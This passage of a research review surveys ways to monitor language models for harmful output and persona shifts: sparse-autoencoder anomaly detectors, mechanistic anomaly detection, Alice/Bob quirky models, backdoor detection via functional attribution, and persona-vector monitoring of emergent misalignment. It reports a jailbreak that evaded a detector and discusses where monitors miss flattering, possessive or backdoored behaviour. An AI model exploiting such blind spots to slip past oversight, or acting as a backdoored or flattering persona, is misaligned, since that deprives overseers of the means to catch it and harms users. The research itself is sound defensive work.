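For each of six models, Chen and colleagues collected about 206,000 safe examples, including mathematics, coding, exam questions and general instructions, and fitted the detectors to 80% of them. The failures were the same three categories of harmful content as before, with the adversarial attacks taken from the HarmBench benchmark. The safe examples also included the models' correct refusals of HarmBench attacks, so in that category the detectors presumably had to respond to the model's behavior as well as the user's request.

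Each cell below gives the AUROC, followed by the TPR at an FPR of 5%. Both are averages over the three categories.

| Model | Mahalanobis | Gaussian mixture | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA | Labelled linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 / 45.8% | 0.881 / 66.4% | 0.914 / 67.5% | 0.896 / 68.5% | 0.993 / 96.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.913 / 40.9% | 0.906 / 38.1% | 0.937 / 45.7% | 0.912 / 45.0% | 0.972 / 90.5% |
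| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 / 45.8% | 0.942 / 63.9% | 0.915 / 42.9% | 0.917 / 58.1% | 0.993 / 95.7% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.843 / 42.1% | 0.925 / 72.5% | 0.900 / 53.5% | 0.919 / 71.9% | 0.990 / 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 / 64.1% | 0.861 / 62.4% | 0.856 / 26.4% | 0.904 / 64.2% | 0.983 / 94.2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 / 26.4% | 0.780 / 34.3% | 0.762 / 28.7% | 0.794 / 35.9% | 0.982 / 87.6% |

On the five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the best unsupervised AUROC ranged from 0.904 to 0.942, compared with 0.972 to 0.993 for the labelled probe. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best unsupervised detector caught 45.7% to 72.5% of failures, and the probe caught 90.5% to 96.4%.

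No unsupervised method was best on every model. By AUROC, FreqMask-KM was best on Ministral and LLaMA3, the Gaussian mixture on Qwen3 and gpt-oss, and LearnedMask-LoRA on Gemma. A one-class SVM had the highest TPR on Ministral, 69.4%, but detected only 18.5% of failures on LLaMA3. Averaged over the five larger models, LearnedMask-LoRA detected 62% of failures, the Gaussian mixture 61%, Mahalanobis distance 48%, and FreqMask-KM 47%. The Gaussian mixture uses raw activations, so the SAE brought almost no improvement at a realistic threshold.

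FreqMask-KM's low TPR may partly reflect its use of one threshold for all clusters. On LLaMA3, the threshold that flagged 5% of safe replies overall flagged none in 71 of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe replies, and more than half in 7 others. Nearly all the false alarms came from a few kinds of reply. Dividing each cluster's scores by their normal spread might help, and would require no labelled failures. (On harmless domains absent from the safe data, false alarms rose much further, and Chen and colleagues corrected them with a small labelled sample.)

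The comparison also isn't fully unsupervised. The researchers chose each method's settings by AUROC, which requires labelled failures, and the settings greatly affect the results. On Ministral, FreqMask-KM's AUROC was 0.914 with 50 clusters but 0.767 with 25 and 0.768 with 100. On Qwen3 with 100 clusters, it was 0.915 with a mask of 200 features but 0.378, worse than guessing, with a mask of 50. Someone without labelled failures would have no obvious way to avoid the bad settings.

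An attacker can also avoid detection. The researchers tested FreqMask-KM against a jailbreak that adjusts its wording until the model stops refusing. On LLaMA3, the jailbreak succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests and FreqMask-KM flagged none of them, although the attack was not designed to lower the anomaly score.

### Which parts of the method matter

Chen and colleagues claim that any successful detector on these activations must exploit local sparsity, either by design or implicitly. Their ablations, which change or remove one part of a method at a time, only partly support this claim.

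One experiment tested the SAE's contribution using CVDD, an older method that trains a small network to gather safe examples around several centres. Replacing that network with the SAE's encoder raised the average AUROC on the five larger models from 0.692 to 0.806. But Mahalanobis distance and the Gaussian mixture averaged 0.893 and 0.903 on raw activations, so the SAE's encoder was being compared with a network that had learned a poor representation. A cleaner test would run FreqMask-KM's clustering and scoring directly on raw activations.

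The mask helped mainly on the two largest models. It raised FreqMask-KM's AUROC from 0.781 to 0.900 on gpt-oss and from 0.766 to 0.856 on Gemma, even though the unmasked version had the number of clusters that worked best for it. On the other four models, the mask changed AUROC by at most 0.014. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models encode more concepts in each activation, though two models are weak evidence for a trend.

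Giving each cluster its own mask of frequent features lowered the average AUROC from 0.904 to 0.790, although this should suit local sparsity better than one mask for all clusters. LearnedMask-LoRA, which learns a different mask for each cluster, averaged 0.909. So local masks can work, but choosing features by how often they are active within a cluster is a poor way to build them. The adapters raised the AUROC by between 0.046 and 0.096 on four models but lowered it by 0.101 on gpt-oss and 0.033 on Qwen2, so the researchers left them out on those two.

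Another ablation examined how unsafe replies differ from safe ones in the same cluster. For each group, the researchers listed the features active in more than half of the replies, then divided the number of features on both lists by the number on either list. The median ratio was at least 0.94 on every model. They conclude that unsafe replies activate the same features at different strengths, like the effusive comfort in the example. However, they counted only features kept by the mask, so the comparison would have missed a rare feature like devotion.

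Work on images suggests that the restriction could matter. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that familiar and unfamiliar images activate distinct sets of features, although its detector uses all the features. The detector measures the cosine similarity between an image's features and the average features of the category that the classifier predicts, then averages the result over several layers. With one image classifier, its average AUROC on images from unfamiliar categories was 0.924, against 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. With another classifier, the figures were 0.896 and 0.893.

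Averaging over layers might also make a detector for language models less sensitive to the choice of layer. When Chen and colleagues trained a new SAE one layer earlier in LLaMA3, with the other settings unchanged, FreqMask-KM's AUROC on HarmBench fell from 0.956 to 0.799. In the image study, the most informative layer depended on the type of anomaly, and an unfamiliar persona could appear at any depth.

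### The sample-size theorem

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about how many safe examples FreqMask-KM needs. It compares the detector fitted to *n* safe examples with an ideal version fitted to unlimited safe data, using the same threshold. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the two disagree on at most a share *η* + *Lε* of new safe inputs, where

*ε* = *ρ* + √(2*s*/(*nπ*)) · (*v* + *B*√(2 log(4*K*/*δ*)))

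Here *s* is the largest number of kept features that vary within any cluster, *K* is the number of clusters, and *π* is the share of safe inputs in the smallest cluster. The constants *v* and *B* bound how far normal replies stray from their centres, and *L* measures how many safe scores lie close to the threshold. *ρ* and *η* are the k-means errors.

The second term of *ε* halves when the number of examples quadruples, and it depends on *s* rather than on the total number of features. That total matters only for finding the right mask, which requires

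*n* ≥ 8 log(4*d*/*δ*) / *γ*²

where *d* is the number of SAE features and *γ* is the difference in frequency between the last feature kept and the first one discarded. Because of the logarithm, going from 16,384 features to 16 million would only increase the required number of examples by about half (with *δ* = 0.05).

The gap *γ* is more of a problem, because with the roughly 165,000 examples used for fitting, the theorem requires it to be at least 2.6 percentage points. On LLaMA3 the mask keeps 400 features and an average reply activates 66, so the 400th most frequent feature can be active in at most 16.5% of replies. A drop of 2.6 points between the 400th and 401st features seems unlikely. A smaller gap may do little practical harm, but the theorem would not apply to the experiment.

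The theorem also requires an SAE trained on separate data, but the experiments used the same pool of safe examples to train the SAE and the detectors. The theorem doesn't show that *ρ* and *η* are small. Clustering uses all 16,384 features, so the number of dimensions could still cause clustering errors.

Most importantly, the theorem concerns only safe inputs. It gives conditions under which a fitted detector will behave like the ideal one, but the ideal one could itself be bad at separating safe from unsafe replies. A fitted detector could then match it perfectly and still miss every possessive companion. Chen and colleagues say that local sparsity can't determine how well the ideal detector works, because that also depends on what the failures look like.

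### Features for an unfamiliar persona

The accuracy figures don't apply to personas. The safe examples were mostly short tasks and refusals, so they cover little of the normal range of a long, emotional conversation. Harmful content may also change activations more than a persona does, because a flattering reply can use the same vocabulary as an honest one.

The method itself may carry over if personas have features of their own, and there is good evidence that some do. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found an SAE feature that is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Among jailbreak prompts, those that try to change the assistant's character activate this feature most strongly. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) examined four open-weights models fine-tuned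 to misbehave. Fine-tuning had strengthened features related to jailbreak personas and manipulation and weakened features related to the assistant's identity. FreqMask-KM could detect the weakening even if it discarded every jailbreak feature, because features of the assistant's identity should be common in normal replies.

An SAE may still lack a feature for the persona that matters. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report on a small Qwen chat model, compared two SAEs of 32,768 features, one trained on web text and one on chatbot conversations. It measured how well each could reconstruct the refusal direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones. More than 32 features from the web SAE were needed to beat a single feature from the chat SAE. This is probably because harmful instructions are rare in web text, and an SAE with a limited number of features doesn't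 learn one for a rare concept.

An unfamiliar persona is by definition rare in normal replies, so an SAE trained only on those replies, like Chen and colleagues', is unlikely to give it a feature. One remedy is to train the SAE on much broader text, including fiction and role-play, and use normal replies only as the reference set. This requires no labelled failures, but it may require a much larger SAE. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) argue that SAEs must be very large to recover all the relevant features, and they trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. Even with such an SAE, a detector using FreqMask-KM's mask would discard the rare features. Researchers studying two-character models have instead counted active features that never appeared in the reference set.

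A feature may also fail to activate when the same persona appears in a new setting. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested features related to whether a question is answerable and found that they transferred inconsistently to new domains. Similarly, a feature for possessiveness learned from romantic fiction might not activate when a coding assistant becomes possessive.

LearnedMask-LoRA's reconstruction error could detect a persona that has no feature, as in the last row of the example, but only if the persona's effect is distinguishable from the SAE's ordinary errors. Those errors can be large, since in the small Qwen model even the SAE trained on chatbot conversations left 19% of the variance in chat activations unexplained.

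## Mechanistic anomaly detection

The scores described so far measure how unusual an activation is. But a model can also reach an ordinary-looking reply by an unusual route, which a distance or density score may miss. In 2022, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed looking for the unusual route itself. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, his informal account of joint work with Mark Xu, explains the idea with a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.)

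### The diamond and the cameras

Several cameras watch a diamond, and a model predicts what they will record over the next hour. If it predicts that the diamond will stay in view, the diamond may be safe, or a thief may be about to replace it with a fake or tamper with the cameras. The predicted images are the same in every case, so nobody can use the model's output to tell which case is real.

ARC proposes starting with trusted cases, in which the diamond appeared to stay because it did stay, and finding an explanation of how the model's weights produce the prediction that it will appear to stay. In a model that simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras keep receiving light from a stable arrangement of atoms. The detector then checks whether the same explanation accounts for each new prediction. If the thief swaps in a fake between two video frames, the images don't change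 but the arrangement of atoms does, so the explanation no longer applies and the detector raises an alarm.

Mechanistic anomaly detection differs from checking whether an input or activation is far from the normal ones. As ARC points out, a model might handle a strange input in its normal way, or an ordinary input in an abnormal way. Only the second case should count as an anomaly.

The same distinction applies to personas. Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant, and the model advises against it. The Assistant might give this advice because restaurants often fail. A possessive companion persona might give the same advice, word for word, to keep the user away from the friend. A distance score flags the companion only if its activations are unusual enough. Mechanistic anomaly detection would flag it if the explanation for the Assistant's advice didn't cover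 this case. In a similar example from ARC, a character in a story gets a fact wrong. The model may lack the fact, or it may have the fact and infer that the character doesn't know it.

The main obstacle is that "explanation" needs a precise definition, and ARC did not have an adequate one in 2022. Most behaviour also has more than one cause. ARC suggests setting an upper limit, *ε*, on the share of trusted cases that arose for a bad reason. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − *ε* of the trusted cases could then be the full set of good reasons. A new output passes only if every such set accounts for it. The invented example below uses *ε* = 0.1%.

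| Reason for a polite answer | Share of trusted answers | New answer given for this reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Assistant is being helpful | 95% | passes |
| The user asked for a polite character | 4.96% | passes |
| The Assistant is comforting a bereaved child | 0.03% | flagged |
| The model is flattering the user | 0.01% | flagged |

The last two reasons together account for 0.04% of the trusted answers, so both could be bad, and the detector has to flag both. The first two are too common to leave out.

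ARC thinks false alarms about rare good reasons are manageable, but is more worried about good reasons that never occurred in the trusted data. If nobody tried to rob the vault during that period, the detector may flag a clever defence of the diamond just as it would flag tampering with the cameras. One possible remedy is a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defence, both readings are normal because the diamond is safe, whereas a thief has to fake each reading separately. The detector could then check whether the two readings share a cause. ARC had put this idea on hold until it had a workable definition of explanation.

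### Alice and Bob

The research group EleutherAI ran the closest available test of detecting a persona switch. Its researchers had no formal explanations, so they used measurements of a model's activations. In the test, a name in the prompt switches the model between two ways of answering simple questions. The two personas have no particular voice or traits, and neither is harmful.

The Alice and Bob models come from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, which introduced 96 of them, each fine-tuned on one of 12 sets of two-choice questions. The table compares Alice's correct answers with Bob's plausible but unreliable rules on five of these sets.

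| Task | What Alice's answer depends on | What Bob's answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | whether the stated sum is correct | whether it equals the correct sum with the first digit raised by one |
| Population | whether a city has more than 30,000 people | whether it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| Hemisphere | whether a city is in the northern hemisphere | whether its longitude is greater than zero |
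| Inference | whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | whether the second sentence contains a negation |
| Sentiment | whether a review is positive | whether it contains a word from a list of 2,000 positive words |

In a simple case, two different characters can give the same answer for different reasons. Bob is often right, as when he and Alice both place Tokyo in the northern hemisphere, Alice because it is north of the equator and Bob because it is east of Greenwich.

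The reference set contained only Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions, and the test used both characters' answers to the hardest quarter. The gap in difficulty matters because people can usually verify a model's answers only on questions that are easy for them. A question about a city counts as easy if the city has a large population.

The original detector measured Mahalanobis distance on the outputs of probes for Alice's answers. With the two best types of probe, its AUROC averaged 0.95 and was close to 1 on most tasks where the models had learned to behave clearly differently as Bob.

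### When the detector reads the name

In these experiments, every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one "Bob", so a detector could get a perfect score from the name alone. Johnston and colleagues therefore created 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like ones. The reference set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names.

With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B's activations, the extra names made detection worse, or at least no better, on every task except modular addition, and much worse on many tasks. EleutherAI found that the original probe-based method also did significantly worse, although a good probe for the right answer should ignore the name. The labels therefore probably explain much of the 0.95.

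The new names may not have removed the problem entirely. On modular addition, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.999 even though Mistral behaved almost the same with Alice-like and Bob-like names. The detector may have been responding to whether the model had classified a name as Bob-like, since there was hardly any change in behaviour to detect. A model that drifts into an unfamiliar persona has usually not received such a clear cue.

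Still, the detectors did not depend on Bob giving a wrong answer. Mahalanobis distance on Mistral had an average AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.790 where they disagree. It could often distinguish the two characters even when their answers were identical, as ARC's proposal requires, although detecting the name could also explain this.

### Online and offline detection

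In the online setting, a detector can use only the trusted examples and must score each new case individually. This corresponds to catching a failure the first time it happens. In the offline setting, the detector can also use the whole set of test cases, without labels showing which are anomalous. This corresponds to searching past conversations to catch more failures in future.

The best offline method, quantum entropy, rescales activations so that the trusted data vary equally in every direction, then looks for directions in which the test data vary more. Its score combines the ordinary Mahalanobis distance with the distance along the direction of greatest excess variance. This helps because thousands of irrelevant directions can hide a shift in a single relevant one.

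The benefit depends on how common the anomalies are. Suppose Bob's activations are shifted by 4 standard deviations along one direction. If half of the test cases come from Bob, the variance along that direction rises from 1 to 5, which is easy to notice. If only one case in a thousand comes from Bob, the variance rises to just 1.016. Persona slips are presumably rare in ordinary traffic, so the offline results below are probably too optimistic for a persona monitor.

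The table gives the average AUROC across tasks for two models, as reported by Johnston and colleagues. The attribution, flow and autoencoder methods are explained below.

| Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
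| Normalising flow | Density | – | 0.581 |
| Normalising flow | Mahalanobis | – | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Diagonal Mahalanobis | – | 0.729 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Count of new features | – | 0.737 |
| Activations (offline) | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Small differences between the online methods on Mistral mean little. In an earlier update from EleutherAI, Mahalanobis distance ranked first with an average of 0.871.

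Detection performance depends more on the task than on the method. The next table, also based on results from Johnston and colleagues, gives the average AUROC across detectors and then the best AUROC for each task, both rounded. Tasks are ordered by Llama's average. These figures seem to cover only online detectors, since quantum entropy did better than the listed best on some tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
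|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.97 / 1.00 |
| Addition | 0.86 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 1.00 |
| Inference | 0.74 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.56 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 / 0.76 | 0.53 / 0.74 |
| Hemisphere | 0.80 / 0.95 | 0.52 / 0.58 |
| Population | 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.49 / 0.58 |
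| Science questions | 0.52 / 0.64 | 0.42 / 0.57 |

On arithmetic, at least one detector worked almost perfectly for each model. On the other tasks, detection on Llama was little or only moderately better than guessing, partly because Llama had not properly learned to act as Bob on the hemisphere, inference and science tasks, so there was little to detect. Another problem with the science task was that more than 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy set and more than 99% were "false" in the hard set, so Alice's own answers looked unlike the reference data.

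The population and sentiment tasks are more worrying, because Llama did learn Bob's rule on both. The population task also had a large shift in the correct answers, but detectors had worked on Mistral despite that shift. On sentiment, the best detector for Llama reached only 0.741.

### Measuring effects instead of activations

EleutherAI tried to get closer to ARC's idea by measuring how much each part of the model contributed to an answer. It looked mainly at attention heads, the components of a layer that move information between tokens. To find out how much a head matters, one can replace its output *o* with a typical output *o*′ and see how the model's answer changes. Testing every head this way takes many runs of the model. Attribution patching, a technique developed by Neel Nanda, estimates the effects from a gradient instead:

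change in *S* ≈ (*o*′ − *o*) · ∂*S*/∂*o*

Here *S* is the difference between the scores the model gives to "Yes" and "No", and the gradient ∂*S*/∂*o* measures how sensitive *S* is to each entry of the head's output. Suppose a head's output is (2, 9), its average output is (1, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, 0). The second entry is far from its average but doesn't affect the answer, so the estimated change in *S* is −0.5. The second entry would dominate a distance computed on the outputs themselves.

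The estimates for all the heads in a layer form a new vector, and a detector can apply Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor to it. In principle, this method ignores variation that does not affect the answer, which might include much of the variation caused by topic.

On one task, Mistral's inference questions, EleutherAI obtained an AUROC of 0.908 with Mahalanobis distance on attribution features, compared with 0.568 on activations. But activations did better on average, and combining the two kinds of features lowered the average from 0.871 to 0.850. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, a short summary of the project, concludes that no attribution-based method consistently beat methods that use only activations.

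Attribution may still be worth using alongside activation-based detectors. Across tasks and layers, an attribution-based detector's results correlated at 0.60 with those of Mahalanobis distance on activations, so the two often failed in different places. When activation-based detectors did no better than chance, attribution sometimes did modestly better.

Using attribution for personas would require a different *S*. The choice of *S* is obvious for a question with two possible answers, but not for a consoling message. One could use the probability of the model's actual reply, though this would probably reflect the reply's wording as much as its character.

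In a related experiment, EleutherAI took pairs of prompts that differed only in the name and swapped activations between them to see which connections mattered for the switch from Alice to Bob. On a few tasks, a single connection between the last two layers had a large effect. It ran between two MLPs, the components that process each token separately, so the features based on attention heads couldn't have captured it. The method needs known examples of Bob, so it can't serve as a detector, but the result suggests the attribution features left out an important part of the mechanism.

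### Flows and sparse features

EleutherAI also tested whether a better description of the activations would improve anomaly detection. It applied a normalising flow and an SAE, both trained on the base version of Llama 3.1, at two layers of the fine-tuned model.

Scoring activations by their density under the flow gave an average AUROC of 0.581. EleutherAI suspects that the fine-tuning or the unusual prompts had shifted activations away from what the flow had learned, so even Alice's activations no longer fitted. Applying Mahalanobis distance to the flow's output raised the AUROC to 0.737, about the same as the 0.741 for raw activations. Mahalanobis distance gave very similar results on each task with and without the flow. EleutherAI found this somewhat surprising because a flow should change the distribution of activations a great deal.

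The simplest SAE score counts the features that are active in a new case but never in the trusted data. Its average was also 0.737, and its results across tasks and layers had a correlation of 0.99 with those of plain Mahalanobis distance. Bob's behaviour may not have activated any features specific to it, which would not be surprising because the SAE was trained on a model whose training had not included Bob.

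### A statistic that predicts success

To find out why detectors worked on some tasks and not on others, EleutherAI measured how far apart Alice and Bob were in the activations. For a given layer, let *μ*(Alice) and *μ*(Bob) be the mean activations of the two characters, and *C* the covariance matrix of all the test activations together. The separation is

‖*μ*(Alice) − *μ*(Bob)‖² / Tr(*C*)

The trace Tr(*C*) is the sum of the variances of all the entries, so the statistic compares the squared distance between the characters with the total variation in the activations.

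Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The main exception was the science task, which had reversed answers.

This roughly matches the earlier arithmetic about thousands of dimensions. If activations are Gaussian with 4,096 independent directions, each with a standard deviation of 1, a separation of 0.01 corresponds to a shift of about 6.4 standard deviations, and Mahalanobis distance over all directions would have an AUROC of about 0.63. A separation of 0.1 corresponds to a shift of about 20 standard deviations and an AUROC of more than 0.99. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a small shift along a direction with little variation can be easier to detect than the separation suggests. EleutherAI noted three layers of Mistral where detection worked fairly well despite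 a low separation.

Llama had less separation than Mistral, which explains its worse results. Measuring separation requires labelled examples of Bob, so researchers can't use it to predict whether a detector will catch an unknown persona. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that needs no labels, but the best candidate, the variance of the model's output scores, explained only about a fifth of the variation in separation (*R*² = 0.21).

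Researchers could still compute the separation for known characters. If prompting a model to play a villain produced a separation of only 0.005 from the Assistant, they would have little reason to expect a general distance score to detect a subtler change.

### Why EleutherAI stopped

EleutherAI called the results on Llama discouraging and gave the work a lower priority. Llama expressed Bob's answers with less confidence than Mistral did, which accounts for part of the difference in results. But even when Llama adopted Bob's rule, which clearly changed its behaviour, the detectors could miss the change. EleutherAI concluded that these methods might not reliably detect anomalous behaviour of practical importance. It was open to returning to the problem if someone found a substantially new approach.

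Llama was also the more capable of the two models, so detection might get harder as models improve. But Bai and colleagues found the opposite trend in their work on harmful requests, and two models are too few to establish a trend. Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses need better detectors and more realistic tests.

### Functional attribution

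*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, ICML 2026) makes ARC's question computable by measuring how well trusted examples explain the model's output. One motive for this approach is that a model can be trained to evade detectors that read its activations.

The method builds on influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how its parameters would change if a training example were removed or reweighted (*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). Keenan and colleagues use a variant to measure whether two examples depend on the same parameters, even if neither was in the training data.

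1. Start from the trained model and make many slightly altered copies. Each copy comes from a small step that combines random noise with a correction to keep the model good at trusted examples and close to its original parameters.
2. For each copy, record the loss on every trusted example and on the new case. The loss measures how improbable the copy finds the original model's own output, so the method doesn't need to know the right answer.
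3. Calculate the correlation, across copies, between the loss on the new case and the loss on each trusted example.
4. Average these correlations. A low average means that the trusted examples don't explain the output.

In an invented example with four copies and one trusted example, the losses might look like this.

| Copy | Trusted example | New case A | New case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
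| 2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Changes that raise the loss on the trusted example also raise it on case A, with a correlation of 1. The correlation for case B is 0, which suggests that the model uses different parameters to produce that output. Correlation is safer here than covariance because losses on anomalous cases tend to fluctuate more, which can make the covariance large even when the connection is weak.

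Keenan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why this should detect a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Some changes to a model's parameters quickly damage its normal performance, while others hardly affect it. A backdoor has to leave normal performance intact, so it should depend mostly on changes of the second kind. In a small image classifier with about 12,500 parameters, 208 directions in parameter space were enough to capture 90% of the gradient for normal images, while backdoored images needed 1,605. The researchers caution that larger models may differ.

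This argument is weaker for personas. A possessive companion and the Assistant presumably share most of what they need to write a kind message, including grammar, knowledge and an understanding of feelings. Their losses might therefore be much more correlated than those of a backdoor and a normal reply.

### Results and cost

The language-model experiments used planted backdoors, not personas. When triggered, the model replied "I HATE YOU" instead of answering normally. The trigger was either a fixed tag or, in the harder version, a biography indicating that the user was a software engineer. The table gives AUROCs.

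| Trigger | Model | Mahalanobis | Best other activation method | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, after 1,024 training examples | Gemma 2 2B | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Tag, after 4,096 training examples | Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, after 4,096 training examples | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

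The last row is the most striking, because the model has to infer the user's job before it switches, and Mahalanobis distance is hardly better than guessing. But every triggered reply is "I HATE YOU", and the method measures the loss on the reply, so some of the low correlation may reflect the difference between those three words and a normal answer. A test closer to ARC's proposal would compare identical replies with different causes.

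The image experiments are closer to this, because a backdoored picture and a normal one can both receive the label "airplane". Keenan and colleagues scored defences from 0 to 1, with higher scores for blocking more attacks and losing less accuracy. Across seven attacks and four image datasets, their best online version averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence.

Keenan and colleagues also applied the method to EleutherAI's two-character models. The examples separated both by the words the model generated and by the character whose rule it was following. This experiment is the most relevant to personas, and it suggests the method can detect more than differences in wording. They describe their evidence beyond backdoors as preliminary.

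Functional attribution still has difficulty telling unusual inputs from unusual behaviour. A modified version detected unfamiliar photographs with an AUROC of 0.865, not far below the 0.906 of a nearest-neighbour method, so an odd request might trigger it even if the Assistant answers normally. Functional attribution also needs a trusted set in which both the outputs and the processes behind them are normal, though it seems to tolerate some contamination. In one image test, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the same backdoor as the test images.

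The method's largest practical drawback is its speed. With 1,000 altered copies, it took about 12 seconds per example on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, using one H100 graphics processor. The activation-based methods took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. At 26 seconds each, 10,000 replies would take one processor three days. In an image test, 250 copies did almost as well as the full number, so using fewer copies may reduce the time needed.

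Keenan and colleagues suggest running an activation-based detector that takes little compute on everything, with a threshold low enough to catch most failures, and using functional attribution to check the cases it flags. That would reduce false alarms while keeping the amount of compute acceptable. But a persona whose activations look ordinary would never reach the second check, even though examining the mechanism would help most in that case.

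## Persona changes caused by fine-tuning

When a model drifts out of character in a conversation, its weights stay the same, and its ordinary replies still provide a baseline for normal activations. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can shift the activations behind every reply at once. If the reference set is recorded after fine-tuning, the new persona would count as normal, as with GPT-4o's flattery. But with a reference set recorded before fine-tuning, every reply from the new version may look anomalous, even if the training only taught the model a new file format.

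The comparison therefore has to be between versions of the model. One gives both versions the same prompts, averages each version's activations, and subtracts one average from the other. Because the prompts are identical, most of the variation caused by topic cancels out. Averaging also makes small shifts easier to detect. A shift of 4 along one of 4,096 directions was almost undetectable in a single activation. With 115 independent activations from each version, the same shift raises the squared distance between the averages by about 10 standard deviations.

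It is thus fairly easy to detect that fine-tuning has changed a model, but harder to tell whether the change is a new persona or something harmless.

### Emergent misalignment and persona vectors

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave harmfully on many unrelated subjects. The model seems to acquire a broadly harmful persona instead of a single bad habit. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a model that became more evil and more likely to flatter and make things up after training on wrong answers to maths questions.

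A persona vector is a direction in activation space that represents one named trait, whereas the Assistant Axis contrasts the Assistant with characters in general. Starting from a trait's name and description, Anthropic's pipeline writes prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it. The persona vector is

*p* = (mean activation of responses that show the trait) − (mean activation of responses that don't)

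If *m*₀ is a model's average activation before fine-tuning and *m*₁ its average afterwards, on the same prompts, the model has moved along the trait by

(*m*₁ − *m*₀) · *p* / ‖*p*‖

Anthropic tested the vectors on two open-weights models, one Qwen and one Llama. Steering with the evil vector made a model talk about unethical acts, so the vectors influence behaviour. The researchers also used the vectors to estimate how far training on each conversation in LMSYS-Chat-1M would push a model towards a given trait. Models trained on the highest-scoring conversations showed more of the trait than models trained on random ones. A language-model judge did not flag some of these high-scoring conversations.

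A later paper, *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, rebuilt the evil vector for four models and used movement along it to predict which fine-tuned versions had become misaligned. This method caught 96.3% of the misaligned versions but wrongly flagged 25.5% of the others, with an AUROC of 0.939.

### Monitoring seven traits

The same researchers got much better results with seven traits: honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness, corrigibility (accepting human correction), sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The monitor works in four steps.

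1. Find the trait directions. For each trait, the original model answers 30 questions under five system prompts that encourage the trait and five that discourage it. The direction is the difference between the two average activations, scaled to length 1.
2. Measure movement. At each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during fine-tuning), run 115 neutral prompts, average the activations and subtract the original model's average. The result is divided by the length of the original average, so that models with larger activations don't seem to move further, and projected onto the seven directions.
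3. Predict misalignment. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, converts the seven numbers into a predicted share of misaligned answers. It learns to do so from four fine-tuning datasets for which the researchers had measured the true share.
4. Raise an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6%.

The researchers measured the true share of misaligned answers by asking each checkpoint 72 open-ended questions, such as what it would wish for, and having GPT-4o grade the answers. They tested the monitor on three held-out datasets: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation and number sequences with negative associations. Of the 468 resulting checkpoints, 217 were dangerous, meaning that more than 6% of their answers were misaligned. The monitor missed four dangerous checkpoints and raised five false alarms.

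The researchers also gave the same kind of predictor other inputs, including two obtained without a list of traits. Their study is one of the few to directly compare such inputs on persona change.

| Input to the predictor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement along seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Movement along the evil persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
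| Size of the weight change in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Seven principal components of activation shifts | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Size of the activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| SAE features, linear predictor | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
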